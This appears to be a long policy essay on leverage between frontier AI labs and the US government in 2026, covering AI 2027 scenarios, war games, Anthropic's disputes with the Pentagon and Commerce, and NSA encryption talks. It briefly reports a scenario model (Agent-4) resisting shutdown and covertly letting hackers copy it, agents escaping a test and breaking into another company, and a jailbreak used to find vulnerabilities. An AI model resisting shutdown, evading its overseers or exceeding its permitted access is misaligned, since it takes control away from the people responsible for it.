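In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's American rivals are three to nine months behind. In a later scenario from the same group, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain is only one month ahead of two other American labs, Elaris and NeuroMorph. China steals Agent-2, as in *AI 2027*, and the White House puts military and intelligence staff on all three labs' security teams and adds security terms to their contracts. The labs all comply but still put capabilities first, because a lab that slowed down would lose the race to the other two.

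After a NeuroMorph model causes the deaths of four hospital patients, the White House sends more federal staff to oversee the labs, and Congress requires the labs to hand over their model weights to the Department of Energy for testing. When the memo about Agent-4 then leaks, the president orders that OpenBrain's and Elaris's models test each other. The results are ambiguous but bad enough for OpenBrain that the president orders it to shut down Agent-4.

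| What happens | Result with one dominant lab | Result with three close rivals |
|---|---|---|
| China steals the weights | Government staff join OpenBrain's security team | Government staff join all three teams |
| The memo about Agent-4 leaks | A joint committee votes on whether to slow down | The president orders a shutdown |
| The race with China gets closer | OpenBrain gets its rivals' computing power (slowdown ending) | A rival gets most of OpenBrain's computing power |

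The clearest difference is what happens to OpenBrain. With no close rival, it is indispensable to the government and receives everyone else's chips, but when it has two close rivals it loses its own chips, because the president can give them to Elaris. The bargaining model predicts this result when the state has a better outside option. Having rivals also helps the government get information, since officials who can't judge one lab's model themselves can have another lab's model examine it.

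But the government loses this advantage when NeuroMorph merges into Elaris and Elaris then gets most of OpenBrain's computing power, leaving the government without alternatives. It tries to keep control through an Oversight Committee, much as in the earlier story. A state that wants to keep its leverage over the labs would have a reason to avoid merging them, even if a merger helped it against China.

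The two stories differ in more than the number of labs, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of that number. In the later one, officials are somewhat more competent, it is easier to make AI follow its makers' intentions, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. A more competent White House might have stopped Agent-4 even if only one lab had been in the race. The embedded staff also fail at their main job. Agent-4 helps run OpenBrain's security and lets Chinese hackers copy it without anyone at the company noticing.

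### What players chose in other exercises

In a game, unlike a written scenario, players can do things the designer didn't plan. The largest set of games with a published design is Intelligence Rising. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) covers 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams play the United States, China and companies such as Google, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop transformative AI.

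Players rarely managed to cooperate unless a government forced them to, through nationalization or a public-private partnership. Nationalization was easier for the teams playing China, while partnerships were easier for those playing the United States. The companies usually supported their own governments. Theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events in the games, but the summary of findings doesn't link it to government takeovers of companies. It attributes government intervention to the difficulty of cooperating in a race, and it describes policy as slow and mostly reactive.

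Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that companies tended to stress safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Officials embedded in a lab could see this neglect, so their presence could strengthen the state's position relative to the company even if they contributed nothing to security.

The summary uses the words "usually" and "easier" but doesn't give figures for how many of the 43 games ended in nationalization or partnership. The findings come from a structured interview of the three lead facilitators, who recalled four years of games they had run themselves. People remember dramatic games better than dull ones, so the facilitators may overestimate how often games ended in a takeover.

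*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one RAND scenario. Each run lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who act as the president's senior national security officials. They first face a huge cyberattack of unknown origin, and about a week later in game time they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible.

Many players noticed that the experts who could analyze such agents mostly work for private companies, so the government might need partnerships with the labs. Attribution also mattered, because players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. The key takeaways include better analysis, tougher infrastructure and a response plan prepared in advance, but not taking over a lab. However, nobody in these four runs played a lab's chief executive, so the officials never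 had to find out what a company would ask for in return for its help.

Even a full count of such choices would give little evidence of how likely a takeover is. If groups like RAND's chose takeover half the time, there would still be about a 1 in 16 chance that none of four groups chose it. More runs would make the estimate more precise, but only for this scenario with these kinds of players. Smith and colleagues plan to wait for more runs before judging which policies are best. They use games to find out which questions matter when nobody yet understands how the parts of a problem fit together.

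Each detail added to a scenario makes the whole scenario less likely. If a scenario has eight steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole has about a 17 percent chance of happening. A scenario can still be useful if it helps people notice a choice they had overlooked, such as who may change an AI's instructions after a merger, or whether using a model inside the company counts as deploying it.

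### The forecasts and events up to December 2026

*AI 2027* soon looked too early to its authors. In July 2025 they moved their median date for a superhuman coder, an AI that can do all the coding of a lab's best engineer but faster and more cheaply, to a year and a half later. In November they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year, but that their medians, the dates they thought as likely to be too early as too late, were somewhat later. In December they corrected a graph and mentioned that Lifland's median at publication had been 2030.

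The AI Futures Project thinks most of the dynamics in its scenarios would be similar in 2030 or 2035, as long as AI improves very quickly once it can do its own research. This is less convincing for the relationship between lab and state. The claim that only the executive can stop a lab depends on Congress and the courts having too little time to act, and a few more years would give them a chance to write rules before the crisis.

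The courts have been slow to act so far. Judges in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk while the case continued, but they kept the case to rule on its merits, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

Some of the forecasts were close to what happened. Dean expected American labs to reach level 3 security for model weights in 2026, and an outside estimate put them at roughly that level. The White House has also begun to help labs with state laws, one of the favors on OpenBrain's list. Officials pressed Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop bills on AI safety and transparency, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. In May 2026 the administration was discussing a working group of technology executives and officials to examine oversight. Its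 membership would resemble the Oversight Committee's, but it would have no vote on how a lab uses its models.

The forecast that China would start merging its AI companies around mid-2026 looks wrong, because Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba were still separate companies with their own models at the end of the year. The American labs are also closer together than *AI 2027* assumed, so the scenario with three rivals is the better guide to Washington's current leverage.

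In *AI 2027*, China steals a frontier model's weights before the US government becomes heavily involved. In reality, there was no public evidence of such a theft by December 2026, but the NSA was already helping to defend the labs and considering clearances for some AI research. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to change one lab's terms of service. This was a year and a half before officials in the scenario plan to invoke the act, which they want to use to move computing power from weaker labs to the strongest. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks, without a committee or a vote.

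The list of 50 informed officials in *AI 2027* includes ten from CISA but doesn't name the NSA, though NSA staff may be among the ten from the Pentagon. According to Transformer, the NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, while CISA had no access to it. *AI 2027* may therefore have underrated the NSA's role.

In the Intelligence Rising games, players representing American companies and American leaders often clashed over AI in autonomous weapons, but they settled by trading policy or resources. Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over the same subject in 2026 and ended up in court. Compromise may be easier for players in a game of a few hours, who don't have customers, employees or a reputation to protect.

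In the race ending of *AI 2027*, China offers large concessions for a pause, and OpenBrain's leaders persuade the president to keep going. In September 2026, by contrast, the labs themselves asked for a slowdown, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and broken into another company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent answered, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If the state is in a hurry, a lab gains bargaining power from being willing to wait, at least until officials give the work to a faster rival.

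In July 2026, the AI Futures Project moved from prediction to advice, proposing to delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread power across more companies and countries. This is nearly the opposite of its earlier slowdown ending, in which one merged American project holds half of the world's AI computing power.

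## The 2026 disputes between Anthropic and the US government

Anthropic and the US government had two disputes in 2026. The first was with the Pentagon, over what the military may do with Anthropic's Claude models, and it was still in court in November. The second was with the Commerce Department, over who may use the company's newest models, and it ended in a deal after 18 days. Neither began over protecting the lab from spies, but together they are the best real-world evidence of who gets their way when a frontier lab and the state disagree.

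### A $200 million agreement with two exceptions

Anthropic and the US government got along well at first. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, lists the undisputed facts. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then gave it a top-secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analyzing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human making the decision.

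These limits existed only as written terms. Once Anthropic hands over a finished model, it can't change the model, switch it off or see what the Pentagon asks it. Anthropic therefore had the most bargaining power just before it signed a contract or delivered a new model.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to its GenAI.mil platform, and it told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" in place of the company's own restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. For three months its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that lawmakers hadn't foreseen.

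The Pentagon answered that the law already sets limits on the military and that a supplier shouldn't add its own. An offer Anthropic made in December worsened this disagreement. Under the offer, the Pentagon could call the company in real time and ask for an exception to one of the two restrictions. Michael later described this as Anthropic demanding an approval role in military operations. His reaction is understandable, since no commander wants to ask a software company for permission during an attack.

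On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei. (The Pentagon now calls itself the Department of War.) Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and the military's partners, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions.

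The two threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to buy and the second implies that it is too important to do without. They still work well together as bargaining moves, since the first would penalize Anthropic for refusing and the second would take away its ability to refuse.

The agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year to Anthropic. The company later estimated that all the punishments together could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", which is at least 20 times as much. Anthropic still refused on February 26. Amodei, who had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers, wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. In the Nash example, a credible threat improves the state's terms without being carried out. That didn't happen here, probably because Anthropic valued the two restrictions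 more than the money, and perhaps because it expected to win in court.

### The supply chain designation

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), the government had never applied this label to an American company.

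One of the two laws behind the label dates from 2010, when Congress worried that a globalized technology industry left military systems open to attack. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. In a four-page memo, Michael argued that Anthropic fit this definition because AI models are easy to manipulate and the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He also complained that Anthropic had become more hostile in the press and that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

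Government lawyers later dropped the claim that Anthropic could access a model the Pentagon was already running, and conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Their remaining concern was that Anthropic might secretly build its moral views into the next model before delivering it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon along these lines for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, arguing that military planners face real uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. This is a good reason to buy from another supplier, because nobody can fully inspect a large model. It is a weaker reason to treat Anthropic as a saboteur, since a supplier that had signed the Pentagon's terms could tamper with its model just as easily.

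Officials also behaved as if they still wanted a deal. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months. Judge Lin thought the record plausibly supported the view that officials would have made a quiet deal after punishing the company in public.

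Hegseth was right about the other vendors, however. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. This matches the scenario with three close rivals, in which the government can punish one lab because another can take over its work. The Pentagon gave up a model it admired and took on the cost of replacing it. Anthropic lost its largest military customer, and its other business began to suffer. More than 100 corporate customers contacted the company with worries about the designation, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration.

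### Opposite rulings from two courts

On March 9 Anthropic filed two lawsuits, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court (Judge Lin) | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of the military code, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
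| Early ruling | March 26: blocks the measures for now | April 8: refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: mostly for Anthropic | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2 to 1 |
| Next step | Observers expected the government to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and had denied the company a fair hearing beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to order every military contractor to boycott Anthropic. But she stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose its own AI supplier.

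By then, government lawyers were already defending something much narrower than the complete boycott Hegseth had announced. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, an update for contractors, lists what they conceded in court. Military contractors could still use Claude for their other customers. The designation wouldn't even stop them from writing software for a national security system with an ordinary Claude license, though the Pentagon could forbid this in some other way.

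The D.C. Circuit deferred more to the Pentagon. In April 2026, it declined to stay Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing the military's AI supply during the war with Iran, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Their order, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces, acknowledged that Anthropic's refusal had prompted the designation.

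In September a D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support for its conclusion" that Claude posed a risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design so that it wouldn't perform certain security tasks (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had spoken of "spectacular overreach" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

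The two rulings can coexist because they concern different laws. But the judges also differed on how much evidence the government needed for its fear that Anthropic would sabotage its own product. Lin wanted some concrete reason to believe it, while the Washington majority accepted a reasonable worry. A lab that refuses a contract term will nearly always give officials grounds for such a worry, so the majority's approach would make refusal much riskier for every contractor.

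Anthropic made that argument on October 13, when it asked the full court to rehear the case. It wrote that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, shares the concern. It warns that more kinds of conduct can now count as a supply chain risk and that contractors don't know which ones do (CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026)).

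The full court had not decided whether to rehear the case by mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the split between the two courts makes a rehearing more likely.

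For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of work that contractors do for it. The California ruling protects Anthropic against the wider punishments, which could drive away its other customers, although Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal.

### The NSA kept using Mythos Preview

The NSA kept using Anthropic's technology even though it is part of the Pentagon. On April 7 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a program that uses its new model, Mythos Preview, to find and fix weaknesses in important software. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for a general release, so it limited access to about 40 organizations, only 12 of which it named. Two people told Axios that the NSA was using the model, and one of them said its use was spreading within the Pentagon (Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite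 blacklist*). Britain's equivalent of the NSA had access through the country's AI Security Institute.

This reversed the usual direction of security assistance, because a company was helping the state protect itself. Anthropic decided who got the Mythos model, and it had briefed senior officials on it before anyone outside the company could use it. Anthropic also put substantial resources into securing critical software at no charge to its national security customers.

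On April 17 Amodei met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Both sides called the meeting productive, and Axios' sources expected the next talks to focus on departments other than the Pentagon. Some in the Pentagon thought Anthropic's behavior had proved that the military couldn't count on it in an emergency, while others in the administration wanted the fight to end so they could use its tools.

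The White House heard Anthropic out because the company was useful to the NSA. That usefulness also helped its case in California, where Lin cited the Mythos talks as a sign that officials didn't really fear sabotage. But the Pentagon kept the designation in place and won the Washington case five months later. One agency can depend on a lab while another punishes it, and neither has to consider all the harm it does to the other.

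### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 2 Trump signed the executive order that set up classified testing of models' cyber abilities. It also called for a voluntary framework under which labs would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Participating labs would give up some secrecy and perhaps some time, and officials would get a warning before a dangerous capability reached the public. The order explicitly does not require a license, so formally the government still depended on the labs' voluntary cooperation.

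Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department went much further and sent Anthropic an export-control order covering Fable 5, its new model for the general public, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. To be sure of complying, the company shut both models off for everyone (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026)). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

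The shutdown probably hurt the government too. The parts of the NSA that had been working with Mythos 5 would have lost access to it, as every other customer did, though the order didn't cover the older Mythos Preview.

The Commerce Department cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood the reason to be a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. According to the Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, Amazon researchers had reported a jailbreak that let Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to demonstrate a vulnerability.

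A test at the NSA had also alarmed officials. Senator Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had reported that Mythos 5 got into almost all of the agency's cyber systems within several hours in a controlled test (Chomsky, in *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models*). Some people later retold this as an AI breaking into classified systems, but the agency was checking what the model could do, and the model didn't escape or attack anyone on its own initiative. The result is therefore evidence of the model's skill, not of disobedience by the model or carelessness by Anthropic. It is still worrying, because a hostile user with the same model could try the same thing on less well-defended networks.

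Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. It amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and the demonstration the company reviewed had revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic also pointed out that no known safeguard stops every jailbreak, so no lab could release a new model if one narrow failure were enough to require a recall.

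This reply answers the concern about Fable 5 better than the one about Mythos 5. If Mythos 5 could get through most of the NSA's systems in hours, a government would want to control who has it even if nobody found a jailbreak. The order treated the two models alike, which suggests either that officials didn't trust Fable 5's safeguards or that they wanted to act quickly and sort out the details later.

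Chomsky adds an unofficial account that the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the problem and temporarily disable the model, and that when the company refused, officials chose export controls as the fastest way to block it. The account is secondhand, and Anthropic doesn't mention such a request in its statement. It does say the government had given it "verbal evidence", so the two sides had talked about the jailbreak at some point.

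Anthropic had also cooperated before the launch. American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organizations had spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. This cooperation did not protect the company when officials changed their minds.

### The terms for getting the models back

Anthropic went to court within a week of Hegseth's formal designation, but in June it obeyed at once and negotiated. It had less choice in June because the order took its best product away from all its customers, whereas a Pentagon ban shuts it out of only one group of customers. While it argued in court, it would have lost sales and users every day, and Fable 5 would have aged as competitors released new models. In Rubinstein's terms, Anthropic was by far the more impatient side.

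The government was also somewhat impatient, and the order in which it restored access reflects this. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable 5 stayed off (Fortune (2026)). Cutting off these users had done the most damage to national security, so they regained access before ordinary customers, whose absence hurt mainly Anthropic.

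The Commerce Department dropped the rest of the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back on July 1. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them before they caused harm, according to DW and The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Thomas and colleagues, who saw the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, report that Anthropic also agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to tell it about any malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

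Some of this required little change from Anthropic, which was already watching for misuse and keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. The promise about future models is a bigger concession because nobody knows what the protocols will require. Lutnick's reservation also lets the Commerce Department decide what counts as a change of circumstances. Hart would call this a residual right of control, and the government got it without buying a share of the company or paying anything.

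The administration gave up less. It let the models back onto the market and could no longer claim that they were too dangerous for foreigners to use. It also made its policy look erratic. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the approach volatile and argued that it undercuts global safety and governance.

Lutnick described the talks as two weeks of work to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune (2026)). His department's spokesman said the aim was to protect security and keep the United States in the lead on AI. This justification differs from the one about a jailbreak, which is a defect that a company can fix and a tester can check. "Alignment" with the national interest could cover almost any disagreement between a lab and the White House.

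### GPT-5.6 and the objection from David Sacks

While Anthropic was negotiating, the White House asked OpenAI to delay the general release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed to release the model in stages (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*). Nobody had to threaten OpenAI publicly, because it had just seen its main competitor lose two models in one evening. OpenAI gave up some early sales, and the White House got the delay without a legal fight or having to show that it had the power to require it.

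OpenAI fared better than Anthropic had, because it could still serve some customers from the start. Other labs will probably conclude that they lose less by accepting a request early than by waiting for an order. They may also conclude that friendly relations with the administration don't exempt a company, since OpenAI had signed the Pentagon's terms and still had to wait.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's chief adviser on AI, objected publicly. He wrote that Trump had declared a year earlier that the way to win the AI race was to be "pro-innovation", and warned, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." The concern is that American labs would have to wait for officials while Chinese labs would not. Axios noted that developers were already turning to Chinese open models, partly to save money. Investors also disliked the uncertainty. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky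 called the new policy "hugely bearish", and Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said he supports clear rules but finds it hard to build "when there's a moving target".

Sacks has a point about the size of the delay. If the American lead in released models is about three months, a 30-day wait for each model would use up about a third of it. But a lab can keep doing research with a model it hasn't released, so the wait doesn't shorten the lead in what the labs know. It may even help preserve that lead by delaying distillation.

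The objection also depends on how close Chinese models are in the areas that worry officials. Axios cites two evaluations in which Chinese systems matched the best American models on cybersecurity. If so, holding back an American model does little to keep dangerous skills from attackers. But the British and American tests of Kimi K3 a few weeks later suggested that Chinese systems had not caught up. On that evidence, a short delay can still give defenders useful time, which weakens Sacks's argument about models like Mythos 5 but not about models with ordinary abilities.

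### Whether this amounts to licensing

A licensing system requires a company to get official permission before it can sell something. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) argues that the United States now has one in practice, despite the disclaimer in the June 2 order.

If a lab knows that officials can remove a product after it launches, it will want their approval first, even though no law requires it to ask. Much of the evidence fits this explanation. The Commerce Department took two models off the market by requiring an export license, and it kept the right to do so again. OpenAI changed its release plan because the White House asked it to. VandeHei also reported that other models were rejected or withdrawn.

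"Licensing" may be the wrong word for these interventions. Those whose details are public involve two companies and a few of the world's most capable models, and smaller developers seem to release theirs without seeking permission. Fable 5 was also already on sale when the Commerce Department acted, which made the action more like a product recall. An export-control order was a poor substitute for a license because it applied to foreigners, while the worry was about what any user might do with the model.

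In some ways the arrangement is harder on labs than a real license would be. Owners of American nuclear reactors must meet demanding conditions, but they can read the rules and know which body decides. A frontier lab can hand over its model early, pass weeks of testing and still receive an order on a Friday evening. "Licensing in practice" is a fair description for the few labs at the frontier, but they don't get the assurance a license normally brings.

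The Information reported that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how the government measures hacking ability could help attackers. The start-up founder Siméon Campos also told Axios that labs might "game" published benchmarks to avoid regulation. But without revealing anything about the tests, officials could publish who makes the decision, how long it may take and how a company can appeal.

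The lack of published rules gives officials power that has little to do with security. A lab that can't tell whether it has met the standard will find it safest to agree to whatever officials ask. Competitors can't check whether they were treated equally, and Congress can't easily tell whether a delay was about hackers or politics. A lab with good connections could benefit from the secrecy, so the state doesn't gain an advantage over every company.

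Anthropic doesn't object to government power over releases. Even in its June 12 statement, it said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei proposed legislation along these lines in November. A company that expects officials to intervene anyway has good reason to prefer written rules, because it can plan for them and enforce them in court.

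### How much of the leverage came from security help

In both disputes, officials used the government's power as a customer and its power over exports. They did not publicly threaten to stop protecting Anthropic from spies in either one. The government's power over exports works just as well against a lab that has never accepted security help, so avoiding the security agencies wouldn't have protected Fable 5. The disputes therefore provide little evidence about whether security help leads to hold-up.

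The disputes provide some evidence about particular kinds of integration. Anthropic's security clearance helped the company, even though it would be expected to give officials a way to pressure it, since they can withdraw a clearance almost at will. Lin cited the 18 months of vetting as a sign that the Pentagon had trusted Anthropic until the argument became public. A record of close cooperation can make a sudden accusation look false, at least to a judge who asks for evidence.

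NSA officials learned what Mythos 5 could do by testing it, which seems to have made them more willing to restrict it. If labs notice this, they may share less with the government, or share later. But Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak from outside the government, so a lab can't keep officials from learning about a public model's weaknesses just by sharing less with them.

The politics of the Pentagon dispute also make it hard to generalize from. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of it. Another lab might have refused the same terms quietly and lost only the contract. Politics is a less convincing explanation for the events of June, since OpenAI also had to hold back a model and was not publicly fighting the administration. Two companies are too few to separate the effects of a political grudge from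 those of a model's capabilities.

China mattered more in June than in February. In the contract dispute, the urgency came from a war with Iran, which made the judges in Washington reluctant to interfere. They would probably be at least as reluctant in a crisis with China. The race with China gave the Commerce Department a reason to end the freeze quickly, because every week without Fable 5 made Chinese models more attractive to foreign customers.

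On February 27, Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and added that the government would "not do business with them again". Agencies from the Treasury to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to comply within days, some on the basis of little more than a social media post. A lab that relied on the NSA for its defenses would have had more to lose. Officials this quick to comply might also have stopped sharing intelligence about Chinese hackers with it, even if nobody in the White House had thought of threatening to do so.

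## The NSA and AI research on encryption in 2026

In its disputes with Anthropic, the government used contracts and export controls as leverage but never publicly threatened to leave the company undefended. By the end of 2026, the NSA was both helping the labs keep out foreign spies and asking them to stop a line of research.

VandeHei reported on December 6 that the government and the labs had been discussing the matter privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could break encryption. They hadn't broken it yet, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the research and use it in its own code-breaking.

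A pause is an unusual security measure because it protects a discovery by keeping anyone at the lab from making it. It therefore works even at a lab that a leading state could break into, and outside estimates put the labs' security at about that level (SL3). Officials would have had a weaker case for a pause if the labs had already reached SL5. A pause also requires very little of the government, while the lab has to give up the research.

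| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer | Labs tell officials about their progress on the mathematics of encryption |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face during a test |
| August | The White House and AI companies work on secret safety measures |
| October | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force; Anthropic reportedly pauses its encryption research |
| November | Google reportedly pauses too |
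| December 2 | The NSA urges a faster move to new encryption |
| December 5 | OpenAI and Anthropic confirm the discoveries; the Director of National Intelligence responds |
| December 6 | Axios and Reuters report on the requests and on possible new rules |
| December 8 | The NSA denies slowing down technology |

### The discoveries and the early warning

Much of the internet's encryption relies on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. With RSA, one of the most common systems, a computer can multiply two huge prime numbers in an instant, but nobody has publicly shown a practical way to recover them from the product. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in "the underlying mathematics" of some encryption while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithm and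 withheld their methods. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a message from Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common system.

The two companies wrote that these unpublished weaknesses are unrelated to the discovery Anthropic published on November 30 and don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards. The published discovery was a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption, a newer kind meant to resist quantum computers, and independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. The Financial Times reported that the unpublished work had prompted the NSA's warning, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

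The NSA had a good reason to warn people before anyone could carry out an attack. Foreign spies already record encrypted messages, hoping to read them later. Suppose a hospital takes three years to replace its encryption, and its records have to stay private for ten years. If an attack becomes practical within the next 13 years, a spy who has been recording the hospital's traffic could read something that should still be secret. A later warning would have lengthened that period. The NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies had expected, and VandeHei writes that all three welcomed it. The timing may have been partly routine, because a deadline for upgrading national security systems was set for January 1 (Otto 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

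The warning confused people anyway. In its own notice, the NSA called the discoveries, together with the existing worry about quantum computers, "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. On the same day, it joined CISA and the White House cyber office in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two statements. Both could be true if the attack doesn't yet work on real systems but might within a few years. Few outsiders could tell whether that was the case, because the details were secret. Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, fell sharply in price, and shares in security companies rose sharply.

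By December 5 the government and the labs were coordinating their messages. "Bank accounts are not being drained. People don't need to hoard food", an unnamed US official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) in *The world is not ending*.

### Whether the labs complied

VandeHei found it unclear whether all the labs had paused. But a Reuters story from the same day, which Geo News ran as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. One of them said Anthropic had been on hold since October, and Google's work had nearly stopped in November. The New York Times had earlier described a slightly different request, that OpenAI and Anthropic halt the research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the NSA.

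*NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that four news organizations reported parts of the story within a week. These reports may not strongly confirm one another, because the reporters relied on unnamed sources and may have spoken to some of the same people.

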